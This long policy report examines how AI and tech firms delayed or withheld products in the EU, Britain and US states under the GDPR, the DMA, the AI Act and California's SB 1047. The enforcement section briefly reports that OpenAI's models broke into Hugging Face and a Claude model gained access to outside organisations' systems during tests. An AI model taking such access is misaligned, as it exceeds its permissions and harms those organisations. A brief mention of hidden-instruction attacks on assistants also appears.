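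Data protection law was the main regulatory cause of the delays (Figueiredo 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*), especially where a company had trained on personal data. Image, audio and live video features were affected more than text. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of its data, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

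The study that Euronews covered in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) measures when models became available, not how many people or businesses used them. It therefore doesn't support the article's statement that the rules were "stalling AI adoption". The 11% figure counts short delays and permanent absences alike, so it doesn't measure how long Europeans waited. The only delay that affected the most capable model of its time was the 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic still gave European developers access on the same day as Americans through its API, which lets other software use the model, so a bank in Frankfurt could build on the model in March 2024 before its employees could open the website.

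The figures also count a minor update and a major new model as one release each, and they leave out Apple. A larger problem is that public sources often repeat the company's own explanation for a delay, which may be self-serving. The count of delays is therefore more reliable than the attribution of 56 of them to regulation.

Delays became less common over time. GovAI found no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 that its developer had delayed or withheld in the EU or the UK. The researchers suggest this is because companies have better legal departments and more to gain from selling everywhere, and regulators have clarified how data protection law applies. They add that US national security policy may now be a greater obstacle for Europeans than regulation, since export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its strongest models in 2026.

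### Britain as a comparison

Britain kept the GDPR almost word for word when it left the EU, but the DMA and the AI Act do not apply there. If data protection law alone caused the delays, products should have been delayed about as long in Britain as in the EU. Products held back by the DMA should have reached Britain on time.

The second prediction fits the evidence well. Threads, iPhone Mirroring and Live Translation all launched in Britain at the same time as in the United States. Apple Intelligence added British English six weeks after its launch, but Britons could use it from the first day by setting their phones to American English.

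The first prediction is only partly right. Sora was unavailable in both Britain and the EU for the same 81 days. A January 2025 commentary in Fortune (2025) blamed the regulatory frameworks of both. The DMA cannot have been the reason, because OpenAI is not a gatekeeper. But Bard and the Claude 3 Opus web app launched in Britain without delay, even though its data protection law is much the same as the law that supposedly kept them out of France.

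How regulators applied the law seems to account for much of the gap. GovAI points to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower answers about how the rules apply to training models. Meta's experience fits this. In June 2024 it paused plans to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts in both the EU and Britain. It went ahead in Britain that September with a simpler objection form, though the British regulator stressed that it had not formally approved the plan. Meta waited until May 2025 to go ahead in the EU.

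Britain is an imperfect comparison because it is English-speaking and its governments have courted AI companies. It has had its own digital competition law since January 2025, and its competition authority placed Apple and Google under that law in October 2025. If the authority orders the same kind of access as the EU, Britain will become a less useful contrast.

### Meta's licence for everyone but Europeans

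Developers can download Meta's Llama models and build them into their own products under a licence. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) traces the complaint to the Irish Data Protection Commission, whose requests Meta blamed for delaying the training of its models on Facebook and Instagram posts.

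When Llama 3.2 came out that September, its terms granted no rights in the multimodal models to people living in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there. Europeans could still use the text-only models. In April 2025 Meta kept the exclusion for Llama 4, where it covered the whole family because every model was multimodal.

The terms make an exception for the end users of finished products. A company in Boston could therefore build an app that describes photographs and sell it in Munich, though a company in Munich could not build the same app. The exclusion makes more sense as a way to limit Meta's own legal risk, since it let the company say that it had not supplied the models to anyone in the EU. It makes little sense as a response to worries about how the model would handle Europeans' photographs, because the exception lets the same model process them anyway.

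It also hurt European developers, who have more influence in Brussels than the average app user. Six days before the release, Meta had coordinated an open letter from more than two dozen companies complaining of "inconsistent regulatory decision making". OODA Loop's *Meta to European Union* lists Spotify, Ericsson, SAP and Prada among the signatories. The companies wanted the EU to harmonise its decisions and adopt what they called a modern interpretation of data protection law.

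The companies got part of what they asked for. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, said that a legitimate interest could justify training on personal data if the developer met certain conditions. In May 2025 the Irish regulator let Meta start training on adults' public posts, after the company had improved its notices and made it easier to object. But Meta still did not license Llama 4 to Europeans in April 2025, four months after the Board's opinion, and it has refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

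### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

Apple's disputes are about interoperability, the ability of one company's products to work with another's. Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to give other companies the same access to its operating system that its own products and services have. If an iPhone can pass its notifications to an Apple Watch, for example, it must be able to pass them to a rival's watch. A gatekeeper may take proportionate steps to protect the system's security, and much of the argument is about which steps qualify.

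In June 2024 Apple said it would probably not bring Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to iPhones in the EU that year. It said the interoperability duties in the Digital Markets Act could force it to compromise users' privacy and security. The features arrived in March 2025 in largely the same form as elsewhere, although the Act had not changed.

Comparing Macs with iPhones gives an unusually clear test of which law mattered. The DMA's gatekeeper duties cover the iPhone and the iPad but not the Mac, while the GDPR and the AI Act cover all three. Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on Macs from October 2024, when it was still unavailable on iPhones in the EU. Mayo (2026), in *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU*, reported that Siri AI would also be available there on Macs but not on iPhones. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act can explain this difference between devices.

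#### The call for repeal

On 23 September 2025 Apple published *The Digital Markets Act's impacts on EU users*, which listed Live Translation, iPhone Mirroring and two Maps functions that remember where a user has been as delayed features. Apple said that the Commission had rejected its proposed safeguards. It also said that releasing the features before opening them to rivals would be illegal, and that it might be fined and "potentially forced to stop shipping our products in the EU" if it did.

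Apple was describing what regulators might do to it, not announcing a departure, so its position was closer to WhatsApp's in Britain. Some readers nevertheless took it as a threat to leave. The document did ask regulators to look again at the law, and the next day Apple was blunter. In its response to the Commission's consultation, Apple (2025) wrote that "the DMA should be repealed" and replaced with a more suitable law. Failing that, it wanted an independent agency to take over enforcement from the Commission.

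Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said the Commission had no intention of repealing the DMA. The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* calls changing EU digital law or pausing its enforcement under American trade pressure "a red line". The Commission also maintains that the DMA bans no product and that gatekeepers alone decide what to release, provided they find a way to comply. Both sides are partly right, because the DMA does not forbid Live Translation but does forbid Apple from offering it only with Apple's own headphones, as Apple wanted to do.

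On its page, the Commission also addresses possible retaliation by companies, describing the EU market as "large and resilient" and saying that the benefits of the Act outweigh the risks. In the terms used earlier, it asserts that B is greater than p × D, but it gives no figures for B, p or D.

Live Translation reached the EU that December, while the Act was still in force. Apple said it had needed extra engineering work to comply, and for this feature, at least, that work took a few months.

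#### Siri AI

The dispute resumed in June 2026, when Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant that can act across a user's apps. Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that the assistant would come to Macs and Vision Pro headsets in the EU but not to iPhones or iPads. Apple Watches there would not get it either, because they depend on a paired iPhone. Stan noted in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026) that this time Apple gave no timeline.

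Apple said the Commission's reading would give any rival assistant direct access to private data and let it send messages, make purchases and control other apps. Apple had designed an intermediary, called Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could use the same features as Siri more safely. It offered to launch Siri AI at once and phase in the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

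Regnier described the same offer as a request for an 18-month exemption. In ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), he said that other assistants would not have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users during that time. He said the decision to hold back Siri AI was "Apple's and Apple's only", and compared granting the exemption to a police officer exempting drivers from the speed limit.

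The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Apple wanted to release its assistant first and open the system to competitors later, but the Commission insisted on both at once. The Commission had a sound competition reason to refuse, because an 18-month head start would be a large advantage while people are still deciding which assistant to use. Apple's security worry is also real, because attackers can hide instructions in a web page or an email and trick an AI assistant into following them. But Siri AI faces that danger as well as its rivals, and Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* argues that releasing the assistant on the Mac weakens Apple's case. Macs have long let people install software from anywhere, and many of them hold the same messages and photographs as their owners' phones.

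Google faces a similar duty but offers its Gemini assistant on Android phones in the EU while the Commission runs proceedings to specify how rival assistants should get equal access to Android. This suggests that a company can launch first and argue about the details afterwards, although Android was already more open than the iPhone and Google had less to redesign.

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, held a video call on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). In August, the Commission was still using its website to dispute Apple's version of events (Lefebvre, 2026, *Siri AI en Europe*). Apple released that year's software updates on 14 September. Europeans missed both Siri AI and a file-sharing function called Tap to Share (MacRumors, 2026, *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU*).

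### What each side gave up

| Product | Change for the EU | What regulators conceded |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | New notices, objection form, age screen | Legitimate interest as a possible legal basis, more time for age checks |
| Bard | Clearer notices and more user controls | Nothing beyond ending their objection to the launch |
| Threads | Option to browse without a profile | Nothing |
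| Meta AI | Text chat only at first, with a model not trained on EU users' data | Later permission to train on public posts |
| Claude 3 Opus, Advanced Voice, Sora | None known | None known |
| Apple Intelligence | Little visible change | Nothing known |
| Live Translation | Extra engineering work to comply with the DMA | Nothing known |
| Llama multimodal models | Still excluded from the licence in April 2025 | General guidance on training with personal data |
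| Siri AI | Released on Mac and Vision Pro only | Refused the 18-month plan |

The changes companies made before launching could be modest, as they were with Bard. In June 2023 Google told the Irish regulator that it was about to launch Bard, and the regulator replied that it had not yet seen a proper assessment of the privacy risks. Google launched a month later with better notices and controls, and promised to report after three months on how they were working.

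Data protection authorities conceded more than the Commission did over the DMA. The law they were interpreting was vague, so they could settle what it meant for AI without admitting a retreat. The DMA's interoperability duty is more specific, and exempting Apple would have obviously favoured one company. Legislators may go further than the regulators. Markeviciute reported in July 2026 that the European Parliament was considering the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments meant partly to ease data rules for AI developers. European companies had also asked for easier rules, so launch delays alone do not explain the proposal.

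### Caution, sequencing or pressure

Companies ordinarily launch products in some countries before others, which explains part of several delays. Bard and Apple Intelligence both started in English. The software update that brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, and French speakers in Montreal had to wait for the same update to use it in French. If Apple had launched it in the EU earlier, most people there would have had to use it in English.

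Most Irish people speak English, yet Ireland got Bard, Threads and Apple Intelligence on iPhones months after Britain, so language can't explain the delay there. By May 2023 Google had opened Bard to about 180 countries and territories, many of them poorer than the Netherlands and with a smaller share of English speakers. It left out the EU and also Canada, where it was then fighting the Online News Act.

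Legal caution fits more of the record, and even a small risk of a fine can make waiting worthwhile. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, or $40 billion for a hypothetical company with revenue of $400 billion. If that company sees a 1% chance of a $4 billion fine for launching now, and no risk if it first spends four months on compliance, the expected fine from launching now is $40 million. If the feature would earn $10 million a month in Europe, waiting also costs $40 million, so the company has no reason to hurry. An even smaller risk would justify delaying a free feature that earns nothing directly.

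This explanation also predicts that delays will shrink once regulators clarify the rules, and in GovAI's figures they did. It also fits companies that waited quietly. Anthropic did not campaign over the missing Claude website, and withholding the site would have been an unlikely way to pressure the EU, since European businesses already had access to the model.

The case that companies held back products to put pressure on the EU is strongest for Meta and Apple. Meta's letter came out the week before its licence excluded European developers, and Apple published its list of missing features the day before it asked for repeal. Apple had an obvious interest in making customers notice. Markeviciute (2026) wrote in June that the Siri AI delay had turned the DMA from a Brussels debate into a consumer issue. This timing does not show that the legal problems were invented. A company that had a real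 compliance problem and disliked the law would also delay the product and complain as loudly as it could, since complaining takes almost no extra effort.

The delays have achieved little as a pressure tactic. Apple released Apple Intelligence and Live Translation without getting the repeal or exemption it wanted, and the longer Siri AI is unavailable in Europe, the more reason customers there have to try a competitor's assistant.

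Frontier developers stand to lose more by delaying a model than Apple does by holding back a free assistant, because many of their customers pay for the model itself and can switch to a rival the same day. V therefore grows quickly with the length of the delay. This may be why GovAI found fewer delays as these companies moved from research to selling products, and it makes a long delay over a modest compliance duty less plausible in 2026 than it was in 2023.

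## European Union: OpenAI's 2023 warning and the AI Act since

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI stayed, and the EU adopted the Act in 2024. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into other companies' products.

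### Three days in May

The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. On 11 May 2023 two committees of the European Parliament approved a version that added duties for developers of models like GPT-4. The full Parliament was due to vote in June, and Altman toured Europe between the two votes.

On 24 May 2023, Sam Altman said at University College London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act, but "if we can't, we'll cease operating", and that there were "technical limits to what's possible". He also told Reuters that the draft Act over-regulated, though he had heard that lawmakers would pull it back.

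ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* (2023) names two provisions of the draft AI Act that concerned OpenAI. One would have classed systems such as GPT-4 as "high risk", which meant extra safety requirements, and the other would have made developers disclose the copyrighted material they trained on.

On Thursday Thierry Breton, the European commissioner for the internal market, replied that the rules protected citizens and that "this cannot be bargained". Some members of the Parliament compared Altman's remark to blackmail. On Friday Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave.

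That day The Next Web's *Tech lords threatening to pull services should stop crying wolf* (2023) listed earlier threats to withdraw Google's search engine from Australia, WhatsApp from Britain and Facebook from Europe, and noted that no company had carried them out. The list leaves out smaller withdrawals that did happen, such as Facebook's news block in Australia and the closure of Google News in Spain. But Altman was talking about a full exit from a large, rich market, so the listed threats are the better comparison.

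Breton met Altman in San Francisco the following month. Mc Mahon and Liboreiro's *'No one will leave' the EU market because of new AI rules* reports Breton as saying Altman had told him that people had misinterpreted the remark and that OpenAI would follow the rules, including those on watermarking. Breton argued that no company could afford to leave because the EU's digital market was bigger than America's. The EU has more people, but large American technology companies generally earn more in the United States.

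### Unable or unwilling

Altman said that OpenAI might be unable to meet the EU's terms, whereas Google had told Australian senators that it would not accept the terms of their bill. If a rule is impossible to follow, the cost of complying (c) has no upper limit, and the company has to leave the market no matter how much it earns there.

The high-risk rules were hard for OpenAI to meet because they suited products with a known purpose, such as software that sorts job applications. A developer can test that software on applications, but OpenAI could not list every use of GPT-4, let alone test them all. Describing the model's training data was easier, though the description could help copyright owners sue OpenAI.

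OpenAI's recent conduct made the warning harder to believe. It had restored ChatGPT in Italy less than four weeks earlier, after adding the notices and forms the Italian regulator wanted. Leaving the EU would also have cost it far more than leaving Italy, and Microsoft, its largest investor, was selling OpenAI's models to European businesses.

The warning also required little of OpenAI. The duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025, so the company had more than two years before it would have to leave or back down. Altman backed down at once anyway, perhaps because customers deciding whether to build on OpenAI's models had also heard the warning.

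### The executives' letter

On 30 June 2023, more than 150 executives sent the Parliament an open letter about the Act. Fortune reported that the signatories included Meta's chief AI scientist and the chief executives of Renault and Siemens. They warned that innovative companies might move their activities abroad and that investors might withdraw capital from European AI. They asked for broad principles overseen by an expert body that could adapt as the technology changed.

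Most of the signatories ran companies that would buy AI or build on it. They were predicting what developers and investors would do, not threatening to move companies like Renault out of Europe, so governments had no threat to test. The prediction also came from large European employers, whom ministers have more reason to fear than a Californian company with few European staff.

Companies could not have avoided the Act by relocating, however, because it applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. A start-up that moved from Paris to San Francisco would have had to give up its European customers to avoid the Act, at least until it grew.

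Georg Ringe, a law professor at the University of Hamburg, told Fortune that he doubted the letter would change the law. He expected the rules to hurt start-ups more than "the Googles of this world", which have large legal teams.

### What changed between the drafts and the Act

On 14 June, three weeks after Altman's remark, the Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act by 499 votes to 28 and kept the duties for large models. It then had to agree on a final text with the EU's national governments, which had their own draft from December 2022.

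| Provision | Drafts in mid-2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules | The governments' draft extended them to general-purpose systems that customers could use for high-risk purposes | They depend on the use, such as scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan |
| Risk assessment | The Parliament's draft required it from developers of all "foundation models" | The Act requires it only for the most powerful models |
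| Training data | Developers had to summarise the copyrighted material they used | Developers must summarise all the content they used and have a policy for respecting copyright |
| Detailed standards | Mostly left to technical standards | A voluntary code shows developers one way to comply |

OpenAI got most of what it wanted on high-risk status. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview defines high risk by use case, so a credit-scoring tool that a bank builds on GPT-4 is high-risk, but GPT-4 itself is not. OpenAI must summarise more of its training material than the duty it had complained about would have required.

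The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about twice that, so the narrower duty on risk assessment still covered OpenAI. The narrowing helped smaller developers more.

### Threat, lobbying and national champions

Given the order of events, Altman's threat can explain little of this. In September 2022, eight months before he spoke in London, OpenAI argued in a paper sent to EU officials that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although it could be used for high-risk purposes. *TIME* magazine obtained the paper and reported in June 2023 that the Parliament's text reflected several of OpenAI's requests. The committees had approved the separate treatment of foundation models on 11 May, before Altman's threat, so the threat cannot have caused it.

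Ordinary lobbying is a better explanation, but OpenAI was not the only company making this case. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the main burden should fall on companies that put a model to a risky use. The argument is also reasonable, and some legislators may have reached it on their own.

France and Germany had more influence over the final agreement. In November 2023 they and Italy circulated a paper that opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct, initially without penalties. France wanted to protect Mistral, a start-up founded that spring, and Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, was among the people behind the executives' letter.

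The December 2023 agreement gave the three governments only part of what they wanted. It kept binding duties and fines, but reserved the strictest duties for the most powerful models, eased some rules for open-source models, and left much of the detail to a code of practice. These changes met Mistral's needs more than they addressed Altman's complaints.

The French and German governments were less worried about losing ChatGPT than about European companies failing to grow. This is closer to Lindblom's account of business influence, in which governments hold back from regulating because they fear losing investment, than to the platform power that Uber used. Altman's remark may have strengthened the general impression that the Act was driving AI away, but the governments that fought hardest did so for their own reasons.

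Companies have also won delays without threatening to leave. In July 2025 dozens of European firms, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The EU later postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, but not those for general-purpose models. For example, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that certain users of high-risk systems must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights from December 2027 instead of August 2026.

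### Signing the Code of Practice

The Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, three weeks before those duties began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers who follow it write a framework for assessing dangerous capabilities, test for them, protect the model's weights from theft and report serious incidents.

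Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign. A developer that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies, while one that refuses has to show this some other way and can expect more questions.

| Developer | Response to the Code in 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Signed all of it |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
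| Meta | Refused to sign |

OpenAI, which had warned that it might leave the EU, signed the full Code. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, objected to the copyright rules and said parts of the Code would harm innovation. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code went beyond the Act.

Meta continued to run Facebook and Instagram in the EU and sell advertising on them. Refusing to sign let it object publicly and remain free to argue about what the Act requires, without giving up any revenue. The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for another year, so refusing carried little risk in the short run.

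Signatories that find the Code too burdensome can try to negotiate looser terms long before they would consider leaving. In July 2026, signatories discussed "marginal-risk" clauses with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under such a clause, a developer might release a riskier model if a competitor had already released an unsafe one. The Office said developers could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with evidence and safeguards, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

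### Anthropic's watermark

Since 2 August 2026 the Act has also required companies to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. Anthropic responded by watermarking text from its Claude models worldwide. In July it had signed a separate EU code on marking AI content, along with about 190 other organisations and companies.

A language model often has several suitable words to choose from, such as "grey" and "overcast" in a sentence about the weather, and normally picks one using a random number. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark instead makes this choice using a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers can't see a difference, but someone with the key can check whether a long passage follows the pattern. Short or heavily rewritten passages may contain too little of the pattern to detect.

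The duty put little burden on Anthropic. The company says watermarking barely affects speed and does not make the model more expensive to run. Google DeepMind, which published the technique, had tested it on some Gemini chatbot users and found no significant difference between their ratings of responses with and without the watermark.

#### Marking more than the law required

Anthropic went further than the Act requires by marking text for customers outside the EU and by applying the watermark to everything Claude writes, although the law exempts assistance with standard editing. The Commission gives grammar correction as an example of exempt editing, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*. A watermark built into the model marks text whether Claude is drafting an essay or correcting its punctuation.

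Translation is a stronger example of this problem than proofreading, because Claude chooses every word of a translation, while nearly all the words in a proofread email are still the writer's and the few corrections may not be detectable. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that public relations staff who use Claude to clean up or translate their own press releases could leave an AI signature on them.

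In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, Masnick (2026) worried that people would use detectors to accuse writers of cheating when they had only used AI for editing. A detector can indicate whether Claude was probably involved, but not how much it contributed. Masnick blamed the EU more than Anthropic, and thought the charge of "malicious compliance" (obeying a rule in a way that makes it look foolish) was too simple.

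Dozens of customers posted on X that they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026), but Anthropic said it saw no broader trend. If 50 people each gave up a $100-a-month plan, the company would lose $60,000 a year, far less than it would lose by leaving the EU.

#### Why worldwide?

Anthropic said it had no "durable way" yet to limit the watermark by region. Masnick found this hard to believe, since websites routinely treat visitors differently by country. His doubt gained some support two months later, when OpenAI introduced a text watermark for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only for eligible users in the EU, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*.

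OpenAI left the watermark off by default for businesses that use its models through the API, but let them opt in wherever they were. Those customers may be the harder problem, because the developer may not know where their text will end up. A company in Boston, for example, can use a model to write product descriptions for shoppers in Munich. Anthropic doesn't need to know because it marks everything, including text that customers generate through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

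The two companies interpreted the same duty differently, though both approaches were technically possible. Anthropic chose a simpler system and accepted complaints from customers whom the EU does not protect, while OpenAI did the work of separating those customers from the ones the EU does protect. By December, Anthropic had extended its watermark to many older models and still applied it worldwide, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

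This choice also affects what either company could threaten elsewhere. If Brazil copied the EU's marking rule, Anthropic would have to change almost nothing, so the rule's precedent cost (k) is close to zero for Anthropic. OpenAI would have to turn on the watermark in Brazil and handle any complaints that followed. Neither company would have a believable reason to leave over the rule.

### Enforcement since August 2026

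The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also fine a company just for refusing to provide information.

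It first used these powers in late August, when it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect the models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Many developers had published only a brief summary of their training data, or none. Altman had objected to this kind of disclosure requirement in 2023. The Act kept one, but developers could not be fined for neglecting it until August 2026. Weak enforcement gives a company less reason to threaten to leave, because it can stay without fully complying.

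#### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has gone further with OpenAI and Anthropic. During tests that summer, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and a Claude model gained access to three outside organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

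In November the Commission followed up by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's newsletter. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

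Press coverage of these inquiries up to 6 December reports no threat to leave the EU by either company, or by any other developer in response to the new powers.

One reason may be that the companies have an easier defence than threatening to leave. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it therefore doesn't cover the incidents, which happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission might instead treat them as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

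Leaving the EU could also cost a developer more than the fine. If a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, the maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would equal 15% of a year's EU revenue, or about eight weeks of sales there. By leaving, the developer would lose all its EU sales every year, and it could still be fined for past conduct. A threat to leave over these incidents would also remind customers that the company's models had attacked other organisations.

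The Commission's power to restrict a model's market access reverses the usual exit threat, because the government can threaten to remove the company. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to back enforcement up to and including market removal. But the Commission would have to accept the damage to Europeans who use the model (D), such as a hospital or software firm that had built its systems on Claude. Developers can therefore doubt that the Commission would remove a model, much as governments doubt companies that threaten to leave.

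A fine or an order to fix a specific fault does less damage to users, so developers have more reason to take those seriously. The Commission has been slow even to reach that stage, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. An order to make costly changes to how they train or test their models would give developers a stronger reason to threaten to leave than the questionnaires they have received so far.

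## United States: threats to leave a state or the country

American states that write AI safety laws have more to lose than the European Union does. A developer that holds back a product in Europe keeps most of its staff in the United States, so it can threaten a state with the loss of jobs and tax revenue as well as the product. Opponents of safety bills in California and New York predicted that companies would move jobs out of state and withhold products. Federal law also raises the question of whether a frontier developer could leave the country at all.

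### Moving away and withholding a model

In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from Silicon Valley, warned in a letter to Scott Wiener that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Wiener was the state senator behind SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers test their largest models for the ability to cause catastrophes.

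Incorporating elsewhere is mostly paperwork. OpenAI, like many American companies, is incorporated in Delaware but has its headquarters elsewhere, in San Francisco. Moving the headquarters to Austin would be a real relocation, but it would not have avoided SB 1047 either, because the bill covered any developer that did business in California. States regulate other products in the same way. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states.

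A company that moved would still pay the cost of complying (c), and it would also pay for the move. The threat is therefore credible only if the company has another reason to leave, such as lower taxes. Even so, a governor might worry about losing tax revenue when a move seems unlikely. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. If its employees sold $50 billion of shares while living in California and paid about 13% in state income tax, the state would collect $6.5 billion.

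A developer can avoid a law by refusing to offer its model to residents, but only if the law depends on where the model is available. SB 1047 did not depend on availability. According to Wiener, a developer could escape the bill only by doing no business in California, much as Meta can escape Australia's levy only by giving up its advertising there. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to models that companies developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A developer with no research in New York could therefore have avoided the act by not deploying or operating its models there.

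Keeping a model out of a state is harder than keeping it out of a country. People who live in New Jersey work in Manhattan, and a bank with offices in New York and North Carolina wants the same software in both. Other customers build the model into products they sell nationwide. A developer that withdrew from New York would have to give up these customers or make them turn New Yorkers away, so it would lose more than its sales in the state.

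### The predictions about SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its main requirements for developers were to write a safety plan, limit any significant risks that testing revealed, be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*).

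Most people who predicted departures did not run a frontier developer. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) publicised an analysis by the consultancy Encina Advisors, which concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI industries would close or move. The industry group Chamber of Progress argued in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill would encourage technology companies to "flee the state".

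OpenAI came closest to making a threat of its own. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) quoted Lofgren's sentence with approval and added that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who signed the letter, did not say that OpenAI would leave or name a duty it could not meet. He mainly asked that the federal government, rather than the states, regulate frontier models.

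According to Brice, Wiener called the idea that companies would flee a "tired argument" and pointed out that the bill would still apply to any company that served Californians. He also said opponents had made the same prediction about the state's data privacy law and been wrong.

Others in the industry did not expect an exodus. After Wiener amended the bill in August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In a podcast that year, he apparently dismissed talk of moving as a negotiating tactic. That view is consistent with his letter, but the source is a machine-made summary, Video Highlight's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on AI's Moat, Risk, and SB 1047*, which is an unreliable record of his exact words.

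Elon Musk moved companies out of California but supported SB 1047. In July 2024 he announced that X and SpaceX would move to Texas, and blamed a California law on gender identity in schools. A month later he said the state should probably pass the bill. His AI company, xAI, was still in California at the time.

### The veto

The August amendments replaced criminal penalties for lying to the state with civil ones. They also dropped a proposed regulatory agency but kept a smaller Board of Frontier Models. The legislature passed the amended bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

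In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether anyone was using it for something risky. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

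Newsom did not mention departures in his message, and he accepted that California might have to act without Congress. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state, perhaps out of pride or perhaps as a reminder of what California could lose. It is unclear from his message how much the threats mattered, because a governor has little reason to admit that one worked. He also faced pressure from Congress, where eight members had urged him to veto the bill and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

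### New York and the threat to withhold models

Opponents of New York's RAISE Act warned more about companies withholding products from the state than about them moving offices. On 10 June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025), an association that promotes open-source AI, told the state's legislative leaders that the bill would act as "a de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. It predicted that developers who give their models away would forbid New York companies to use them, and that some AI developers might leave.

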